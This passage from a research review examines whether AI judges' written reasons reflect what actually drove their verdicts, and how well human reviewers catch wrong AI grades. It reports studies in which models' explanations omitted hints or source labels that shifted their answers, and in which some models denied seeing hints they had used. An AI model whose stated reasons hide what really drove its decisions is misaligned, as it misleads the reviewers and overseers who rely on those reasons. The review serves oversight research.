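In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration that modern language models' stated reasons can differ from their real ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that they added text to questions to favour a particular answer. The models' answers shifted toward that answer, but their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the added text. In later experiments, some models trained to reason at length denied seeing any hint while using one.

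Leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is made up. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran a similar test on three small models, with hints such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning left it out at least 80% of the time. They argue that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than false, because a short text can't list every influence on an answer.

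To test this, the researchers had the models write their reasoning many times. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares. An auditor usually has only one stored reason to read, so if it omits the hint, the auditor won't see the hint there, whether the reason is incomplete or false.

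### Swapping the source label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested AI judges in a similar way. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative writing, choosing the better text in each pair and briefly explaining why. After the texts, the prompt gave a made-up source for each, such as a human, a human expert or a language model. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

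The shift is how much more often a judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label. If a judge picks the first text in 58 of 100 pairs when it is labelled "human" and in 42 when it is labelled "language model", the shift is 16 percentage points. This is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The table gives the results for creative writing.

| Judge | Shift toward the "human" label | Reasons that mention the label |
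|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 points | 0% |

The shifts were smaller on factual questions, at 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama, and no judge mentioned the label in more than 2% of its reasons. The word "expert" had a stronger effect, shifting GPT-4o 18 points toward an expert over an unknown source, compared with 7 points toward an ordinary human. GPT-4o never mentioned the label. Even if the label is fair evidence that an answer is correct, a faithful reason would have cited it.

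A reason can also mention a label that made little difference. On factual questions, Qwen mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. On creative writing, labels for whether the authors were educated moved its choices by 74 points, but it mentioned them in only 13% of its reasons. Counting mentions is therefore a poor way to find out which labels affect the choices.

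These judges are now old, and they made one overall choice between two texts. The experiment doesn't show how much a source label would affect a narrow verdict, such as whether an answer names another painkiller. A label probably matters less where the criterion leaves little room for opinion.

### Writing the evidence first

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether criteria and quoted evidence make judges less sensitive to labels. Five small open-weight models compared pairs of summaries under five conditions, which the researchers call probes:

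| Probe | Labels the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| Truth | One summary labelled as a language model's, the other as traditional software's |
| Flip | The same labels, exchanged |
| Placebo | Badges that look credible but carry no information |
| Reveal-after | Exchanged labels first, then the original ones |

In most tests, the same model had written both summaries, so they were close in quality. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

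The judges used three procedures. In the simplest, they chose a summary directly. In the second, they first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, the proposed remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, they had to write notes on each criterion, with quoted passages, before giving any verdict. The system then locked the notes, and the judges had to score the summaries from the notes alone. The table shows the range across the five judges, out of 1,000 comparisons each.

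| Procedure | Chose summary 1 without labels | Chose summary 1 when labelled as a language model's | Ties with those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 460–550 | 750–1,000 | 0 |
| Criteria first | 97–206 | 660–920 | 76–215 |
| Locked evidence | 34–93 | 39–90 | 825–925 |

With locked evidence, the labels raised any judge's preference for summary 1 by at most 1 percentage point, compared with 29 to 49 points with direct choice and 55 to 71 points with criteria alone. Part of the gap between direct choice and criteria alone is a ceiling effect, because judges choosing directly already picked summary 1 about half the time, which left less room for an increase. But criteria alone was also more affected when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The padding moved 9 to 14% of verdicts toward that summary with criteria alone, 4 to 11% with direct choice, and at most 2%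 with locked evidence.

Locking also made verdicts more stable when the labels changed. When judges saw the original labels after judging with exchanged ones, they changed 5 to 22% of their verdicts under locking, compared with 75 to 85% under the other two procedures.

The ties weaken the evidence for locking. A tie was usually the right verdict for these pairs, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also have seemed unaffected by labels. The main test therefore can't show whether locking lets a judge ignore labels and still tell good work from bad.

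The Flip results are hard to explain too. With the labels swapped, judges choosing directly still picked summary 1 in 750 to 1,000 of 1,000 comparisons, although a simple preference for the label "language model" should have moved them to summary 2. Seeing labels changed the judges' choices, but apparently not only because they followed the favoured label. Tapwal and colleagues also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, used only summaries and gave no confidence intervals.

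Even with locking, the judge sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a label can still influence which passages it quotes. Removing names and source labels before grading is a simpler protection, but it doesn't prevent bias from length or a confident tone, which are part of the work itself.

### The halo effect

The halo effect can also be a hidden cause of a verdict. A teacher who likes an essay's opening might mark its evidence, organization and grammar too generously, and find something to praise under each heading. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on this effect in human raters going back to Thorndike in 1920.

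Similar sub-scores don't prove a halo effect, because people who argue well often write clearly too. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four AI judges compare AI answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests the judges barely distinguished the criteria, although some of the similarity may be real.

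The judges also gave an overall verdict, which their own scores on the five criteria often failed to explain. The scores left 26% of the variation in the overall verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so a reader who took the scores as the reasons for the verdict would often have been misled. Computing the total from the criterion-level verdicts avoids this problem because those verdicts then determine the grade, but what determined them is still unknown.

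*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared the reasons AI and human raters gave for their scores on 30 emails by students learning Chinese. The reasons were generally at least as similar when the scores differed by a point as when they matched. This is weak evidence, because the study used few emails and an automatic measure of similarity, but it suggests that similar reasons can accompany different scores.

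### An audit of essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate halo from real differences in student writing. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each of its essays at least three times. ENEM awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies, in steps of 40.

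Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, then measured how strongly the prediction errors were correlated across competencies. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, the judge's overall impression of the essay may have influenced both scores. When judges scored all five competencies in one call, the average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

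In a later exploratory test, six cheaper judges scored 125 of the essays with a separate call for each competency. The correlation fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls may therefore be worth their cost even when they don't make individual verdicts more accurate, as they didn't in the accuracy tests on short texts.

It is still unclear whether AI judges show more halo than people. In the preregistered comparison, the judges scored Portuguese essays and trained raters scored English ones, and the judges showed slightly more halo. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays as the people, on the same traits, and the judges showed less. On one set of essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

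The human raters' figures were between 0 and 0.26 in the earlier analysis, which shows how much the measure depends on who else is in the comparison. Sunkavalli also admits to ordering the second check only after seeing the first result, and calls for a new preregistered test.

Differences in severity were much larger. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. That 219-point gap is more than a full step on each competency. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a judge's overall harshness or leniency doesn't affect correlation. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge was 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

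The human ENEM scores came from practice websites that don't identify their markers, so it's uncertain how far the judges are from a proper human standard. The gap between the judges doesn't depend on those scores, but in English, rewording the instructions changed the order of the judges considerably.

Severity matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges. Adjusting Nova Lite's scores with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when their human scores would have failed them. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no closer to human scores.

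New versions of a judge also changed the scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the same ENEM essays:

| Change of judge | Average shift, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms would have seen scores fall steeply with no change in its students' writing. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity could shift while agreement stayed the same. Rescoring 20 essays under both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. All the judges ran on one hosted platform, so changes in its software may have contributed.

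The judges in this audit could not reason in writing before scoring, and judges that do might behave differently. Even so, the results suggest that a reason such as "The argument needs more development" may be true of an essay but leave out part of why it lost marks, if another judge, or last term's version of the same judge, would have scored it higher.

### What ten verdicts are worth

When a judge marks all ten criteria as met, the reader has ten pieces of evidence about the work only if the judge considered each criterion separately. If one favourable impression settled all ten, the reader learns little more than a holistic score would show. A report may therefore contain far less than ten verdicts' worth of information, even if it gives separate quotations for each verdict. This also affects how many verdicts a reviewer needs to sample.

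Verdicts can be linked because criteria in the rubric overlap. In the ibuprofen case, criterion 2 asks for a warning of kidney harm and criterion 5 for a mention of existing kidney disease, so one sentence could meet both. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tests for such overlap by editing work to pass or fail one criterion and checking whether verdicts on others in the same rubric also change. In an expert-written rubric, 53% of passing criteria and 29% of failing ones showed some redundancy. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that verdicts on similarly worded criteria often stayed linked after accounting for the overall quality of the work.

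Judging each criterion in a separate call can't remove this kind of overlap between criteria, and some of it isn't a fault. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) graded 210 attempts by AI systems on five criteria, and the scores had an average correlation of about 0.60. The paper infers that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities. Even so, each criterion added something to the decision on whether to accept the work. Dropping a criterion because it usually agrees with another could hide the few cases where they differ.

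### When the origin of a verdict matters

An auditor may object that a verdict only has to be correct, however the judge reached it. This is true of a single verdict that someone has checked. If a student's essay contains the required counterargument, it meets the criterion, even if the judge passed it because of its introduction. Neither the student nor the teacher who confirms the verdict needs a true account of how the judge decided.

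The objection fails when people use reasons to look for bias. A company that searched the reasons in the source-label experiment would have found almost no mention of human or machine authorship, and might have concluded that its judge ignored authorship. Swapping the labels and grading again revealed the judge's preference. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can return different answers and explanations for identical inputs. In a label-swapping test, the judge should therefore grade each version several times, so that chance variation isn't mistaken for bias.

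A stated reason can mislead people who use it to predict verdicts they haven't checked. A teacher might read that an essay lost a point for citing no sources, agree, and assume that the judge treats other essays the same way. That assumption is safe only if the missing sources were really why the judge took off the point.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well explanations support such predictions. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected the models' explanations. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

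gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them, the gain is 20%, because the error rate falls by 0.06 from 0.30. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that the model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

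But between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, saying that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. These models were not grading work, so the rate for AI judges may differ. But a teacher who relied on an AI judge's stated grading principle could similarly be wrong about how it graded the essays the teacher hadn't read.

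## How well people catch errors in AI grades

An itemized report can make an invented quotation easy to see, but someone still has to reject it. The case for itemizing therefore depends partly on its fifth premise, that reviewers notice wrong verdicts. Testing this requires counting the correct verdicts they reject as well as the mistakes they catch, because a reviewer could catch every mistake by rejecting every verdict.

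### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong verdicts they reject, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct verdicts they reject.

Signal detection theory uses these two rates to separate a reviewer's ability from their willingness to object. It assumes that each verdict looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects any verdict above some threshold. Wrong verdicts look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of the groups' spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, gives the usual formulas, which assume that both groups have the same spread:

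d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject. "Threshold" is a clearer word for c here because "criterion" already means a line in a rubric.

As an invented example, suppose that reviewers check 100 verdicts, of which 20 are wrong. They see the verdicts in one of three forms:

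| What reviewers see | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts alone | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Verdicts with helpful quotations | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Verdicts with reassuring quotations | 8 of 20 | 7 of 80 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 20%, so d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. Helpful quotations nearly double d′. Reassuring quotations leave d′ unchanged and raise c, so reviewers are more willing to accept verdicts but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

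Reviewers who see verdicts with reassuring quotations miss four more errors than reviewers who see verdicts alone. Overall accuracy would not show this, because the reviewers with quotations still make more correct decisions, 81 out of 100 compared with 76. A reviewer who accepted every verdict without looking would make 80 correct decisions.

Some studies define the terms the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct AI advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. The study counts only cases where the person's own decision differed from the AI's. This is useful because when a teacher already agreed with a verdict, accepting it doesn't show whether the AI influenced them.

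More detail could also make reviewers too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines AI models as overseers, makes two competing predictions about long accounts of how a recommendation was reached. A convincing account might lower sensitivity by making errors harder to catch, or the extra steps might give the overseer more to doubt, so that it rejects more correct work as well. In an itemized report with 35 reasons, a reviewer could object to any one of them.

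### How suspicious a reviewer should be

Accepting most of an accurate judge's verdicts is sensible. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with a decision aid should shift their decision threshold to favor whichever answer the aid gives. The size of the shift depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

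Suppose that 10% of an AI judge's verdicts are wrong, and that missing an error costs the same as rejecting a right verdict. There are nine right verdicts for every wrong one. The reviewer should therefore reject a verdict only if what they see is at least nine times as likely for a wrong verdict as for a right one. If missing an error costs three times as much, the required ratio falls from nine to three. For 1,000 verdicts, the formulas give these results:

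| Reviewer's d′ | Cost of a missed error, relative to a false alarm | Errors caught, out of 100 | Right verdicts rejected, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Equal | 24 | 12 |
| 1.5 | Three times | 51 | 62 |
| 2.5 | Equal | 64 | 15 |

The reviewer in the first row makes the best possible use of their ability and still misses three quarters of the errors, so a low catch rate doesn't prove carelessness. Their checking lowers the share of wrong verdicts only from 10% to 8.8%. Telling the reviewer to be stricter, as in the second row, catches more errors but overturns more right verdicts than wrong ones. Raising d′ to 2.5 catches even more errors and overturns far fewer right verdicts, so an itemized report is most valuable if it improves d′.

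### A wrong mark beside a correct checklist

The largest experiment on teachers reviewing AI marks used a very easy task. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise labelled each of its five answers correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting.

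The mark of 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher reviewed one exercise and entered the mark they thought it deserved. The outcome was the absolute difference between that mark and the fair one.

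| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh marks, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label after adjusting for factors such as the teachers' age, subject and county. The raw averages differ by about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval includes an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on whether the error was harsh or lenient.

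Teachers left much of the error in place, regardless of who had supposedly given the original mark. That mark was 3 points off, and the teachers' own marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. Under both labels, their marks were further off when the original was lenient than when it was harsh, so the absence of an AI effect for lenient marks doesn't mean that teachers corrected them well.

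Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, and teachers answered the questions about ability and responsibility after choosing a mark, so the researchers treat the shares as suggestive. The explanation also fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders even when the mark was harsh.

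The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but no clear effect among their counterparts. The differences between each of these groups and its counterpart were less certain. Still, the results don't support relying on the staff most confident with technology to catch an AI's mistakes.

This experiment can't show whether itemizing helps, because every teacher saw the same checklist. The checklist was also accurate, so teachers had to notice that the total didn't match five correct verdicts, whereas a reviewer of a real itemized report has to find the wrong verdicts. No teacher saw a correct mark, so the false-alarm rate and d′ can't be calculated. The AI label may have made teachers worse at recognizing a harsh mark, or only less willing to change it. The survey also had low stakes, with a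 €0.50 charity donation for each teacher who finished it.

It shows that a grade can be wrong even when the verdict on each answer is correct and a professional reviews the verdicts and the grade side by side. Software could have fixed every one of these errors by adding up the checklist.

### What a count of corrections leaves open

The teaching assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial corrected 11.3% of the AI's verdicts. When Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with their expert's on 60 essays, 15.4% didn't match. If the AI was wrong at that rate throughout the trial and every correction was right, the assistants missed more than a quarter of its errors. This is a rough estimate, because the expert may have read some criteria differently from the assistants.

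Assistants also changed far fewer verdicts on the second writing assignment (about 0.7 per essay) than on the first (about 4.6). Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubrics, which the course instructors had refined between assignments. They may well be right, but corrections would also drop if assistants had become more willing to accept the AI's verdicts. The drop could also reflect differences between the assistants, since a different group used the tool for the second assignment.

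The assistants' scores were more consistent with one another when they graded with FeedbackWriter than without it, but this is ambiguous in the same way. Some of them said that the AI's verdicts made them reread the rubric and notice where they had misunderstood it, which would make their grading more consistent and more accurate. But people also tend to agree when they are all deferring to the same suggested verdicts.

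The logs show that assistants moved a highlight only 11 times across 703 essays. They told the researchers that they used highlights to find the relevant text and saw little point in correcting them after reaching a decision. A stored record of the highlights would therefore show the text the AI selected, which may not be the text the assistant based the final verdict on.

### Checking is a different task from marking

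In January 2026, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, published Williamson's working paper on high-stakes marking, *Principles of AI use in marking*. Williamson warns that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it themselves. The risk is greatest when most of what they check is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking the original task required. The paper draws on existing research and includes no new experiment.

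Studies of examiners help explain what a checker might skip. Williamson describes several examiner strategies. When matching, examiners compare a short answer with the correct one. When scanning, they look through the whole response for a required element. Evaluating is slower, because they consider what the response means and whether it is accurate, clear and logical.

An itemized report can lead a reviewer to check only that the cited text seems to match the criterion, instead of judging whether the work meets it. For example, a criterion might ask whether an essay answers the main objection to its argument. A marker working alone has to decide what the main objection is and whether the essay answers it. A reviewer who sees "met" beside a sentence that begins "Critics might object" may only confirm that the sentence mentions an objection.

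Williamson compares several ways to combine AI and human marking. If the AI marks first and a person reviews every response, the process saves no effort. The reviewer may also be uncritical, or may show anchoring, which means giving a mark closer to the AI's because they saw it first. In the Greek experiment, the 5 out of 10 could act as an anchor under either label.

Alternatively, the AI and a person can mark the same response separately, and a further reviewer looks at it if their marks differ enough. This avoids anchoring because the first person never sees the AI's mark. The reviewer must feel able to weigh a human mark against an AI's, and the exam board has to monitor whether the process flags some groups of students more often than others. *Beyond AI advice* also favours independence, reporting that people and AI are more accurate together when someone combines their separate judgments.

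Parallel marking works better with criterion-level verdicts than with totals. Suppose a pharmacist marks the ibuprofen answer without seeing the AI's report and gives it 4 out of 10, while the AI gave it 8. The totals show that they disagree, and the verdicts show that they disagree on criteria 2, 3 and 4. Comparing verdicts would also reveal errors that cancel out in the total. But parallel marking takes as much human time as marking without AI, and it can't expose a mistake that the person and the AI both make.

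The FeedbackWriter assistants had a habit of deciding before they looked at the AI's verdict, which gives some of the same protection. But the tool didn't enforce this, and the highlighted sentences were already on the screen. A stricter version would hide each verdict until the marker had entered their own.

Ofqual's rules don't allow AI to be the only marker. Williamson cites legal research arguing that if a person approves an AI's decision without scrutinizing it, the AI is making the decision. Having a "human in the loop" therefore means little unless the exam board specifies what the human must examine and when they can disagree. Human oversight could also weaken over time. Many examiners in England are practising teachers, and if far fewer of them mark exams, fewer people will have the experience to criticize an AI's marks.

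### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

A reviewer who looks up the evidence can still end up more confident in a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Participants judged AI answers to questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants weren't reviewing grades, but they similarly had to decide whether to trust or reject an AI's claim.

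In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They gave an initial answer with a probability, discussed the question with an AI model, then answered again. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. The model dates from 2023, and the paper names both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Talking to the AI raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting its answer. They showed some discernment, moving about half as far toward the AI's answer when it was wrong as when it was right, measured in log-odds, but they still moved toward wrong answers. Offering a bonus for questioning the AI well made no significant difference.

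Reading arguments for both sides didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. It did help on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. They also read the 72 conversations in which the AI's recorded answer was wrong and the participant ended up right. In 20, the AI had switched to arguing for the correct answer. In another 40, the participant had got the AI to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A reviewer who has only a written report can't question the judge in this way.

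The second study gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. Half also received a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up.

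| Group | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer | 53 on average | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer and research list | 53 on average | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The table gives an average size for the first two groups because the 106 freelancers were split between them. The research list didn't help, perhaps because experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to be useful. The 106 who saw the AI's answers did no better than the ten people who worked without them. Their scores clustered around the AI's own 75%, as they would if most of them usually deferred to it. The ten unaided people's scores varied far more, and two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106, but ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

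Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who could earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. The same could happen with an itemized report. A reviewer who confirms the quotation about blood pressure in the ibuprofen report might trust the kidney verdict more, although the quotation has no bearing on it.

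The questions were chosen to be hard for the participants, who did little better than guessing on their own. A teaching assistant who knows the course should be much harder to mislead. The participants were more like a reviewer without medical training who checks an AI judge's verdicts on medical answers.

### Pointing reviewers to possible faults

Researchers have tried to help reviewers by having a model critique the work. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to critique code. These models helped people find bugs but sometimes described bugs that weren't there.

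Critiques may counter confirmation bias better than "met" verdicts with quotations do, because they point readers to a suspected fault rather than to evidence that the criterion was met. But some critiques include invented flaws, which can raise the false-alarm rate along with the hit rate, so finding more flaws doesn't by itself mean that d′ has improved.

Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may simply have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

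Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarize, fits this explanation. It found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better. So as AI judges improve, a reviewer who changes verdicts without knowing something the judge missed may make the grades less accurate.

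As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did by reading a leading model's answer and its argument for it. Still, their first study suggests that showing the best evidence for and against each verdict is worth trying in grading.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers to see either an itemized or a holistic AI grade, then compared how many errors each group caught. The FeedbackWriter trial compared itemized AI verdicts with a control condition that used no AI.

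The closest evidence comes from *AI Knows Best?* (2025), in which tutors and online participants used AI suggestions to make decisions about tutoring. Some saw only the AI's label, while others also saw highlighted text, written reasoning or both. When the AI was wrong and people saw only its label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 76%. Highlights did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions, and written reasoning made them accept more. If highlights work the same way in grading, pointing to a passage may save reviewers time without helping them catch more mistakes.

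*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a registered trial in which 1,500 teachers would grade short examples of student work. One group would see no AI grade, another would see an AI grade, and a third would see the grade with some context about the task and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the AI grades would be wrong and others right, so the trial could measure how often teachers catch wrong grades and how often they reject correct ones. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results. The trial also wouldn't test criterion-by-criterion verdicts, because a one-sentence rationale for a whole grade is closer to a holistic judge's comment.

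A later registration, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), describes a planned study in which 3,000 teachers would mark real handwritten work. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant trained to give either fair or harsh guidance. The study could show whether harsh advice still sways teachers when no checklist reveals the right mark. It doesn't vary how the AI reports a grade, and its registry entry has no results either.

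A trial that settled the question would change only the form of the report. Researchers could take several hundred economics essays, have experts agree on a verdict for every criterion, and run one AI judge on all of them. The overall grade would come from adding up the judge's verdicts, so that every form of report gave the same number. Markers would then join one of four groups at random:

| Group | What the marker sees besides the essay and rubric |
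|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Holistic | The grade and a short overall comment |
| Verdicts | The grade and a verdict on each criterion |
| Full report | The grade, the verdicts, and a quotation or reason for each |

Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of citing evidence from that of splitting up the grade. Markers in the three AI groups would first say whether the grade was wrong by more than an agreed margin, then give their own grade. Their answers would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate even for markers who saw no separate verdicts. The essays should include false passes, false fails and errors that cancel out. Preferably, these would be the judge's own errors, since planted ones may be easier to spot.

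The researchers would also need to time the markers. If the full report raised d′ but took twice as long to check, the extra time might explain the improvement. The clearest support for itemizing would be a higher d′ in the same time, or the same d′ in less time. If d′ stayed the same and c rose, the quotations would have made markers more willing to accept the grade but no better at spotting errors.

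Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose markers catch 60% of wrong holistic grades, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. They would need about 150 wrong grades in each group, or more if each marker reviews several essays. If the judge gets one grade in ten wrong, that means about 1,500 reviews per group. Choosing essays so that half the grades are wrong would cut this to 300 reviews, but markers who kept finding mistakes would soon become more suspicious than in an ordinary term.

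## False assurance from tidy reports

Quotations can make reviewers more willing to accept a grade without making them better at spotting mistakes. The result is false assurance, in which confidence in a grade rises more than the evidence justifies. This can happen even when the grade is correct, since a teacher who becomes certain of it because the report looks thorough would have been just as certain of a wrong grade.

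### What neatness is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which confidence should rise. Suppose 90% of an AI judge's verdicts are right. Neat evidence, such as a quotation with a line number and a fluent reason, accompanies 98% of the right verdicts and 95% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts also go through a check that 98% of the right ones pass, but only 50% of the wrong ones. For either feature:

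confidence = *ra* ÷ (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

Here *r* is the share of verdicts that are right, *a* is the share of right verdicts with the feature, and *b* is the share of wrong verdicts with it. For 1,000 verdicts, the results are:

| Feature | Right verdicts with it | Wrong verdicts with it | Chance that a verdict with it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neat evidence | 882 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 90.3% |
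| Passed check | 882 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 94.6% |

Neat evidence justifies only 0.3 percentage points of extra confidence in a verdict. If it raises a teacher's confidence from 90% to 97%, 6.7 of those 7 points are false assurance. Passing the check is stronger evidence that a verdict is right, because half of the wrong verdicts fail it. Failing is even stronger evidence that a verdict is wrong, since a verdict that fails has only about a 26% chance of being right.

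Checking only that a cited source exists can also be nearly worthless. In the study of AI answers about Colombian law, only about one faulty citation in 30 pointed to a law that didn't exist. If an AI judge's wrong verdicts followed the same pattern, an existence check would pass about 97 of the 100 wrong ones. Even if the check also passed every right verdict, a pass would raise confidence only to 90.3%, the same level as neat formatting.

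### When explanations persuade and when they help

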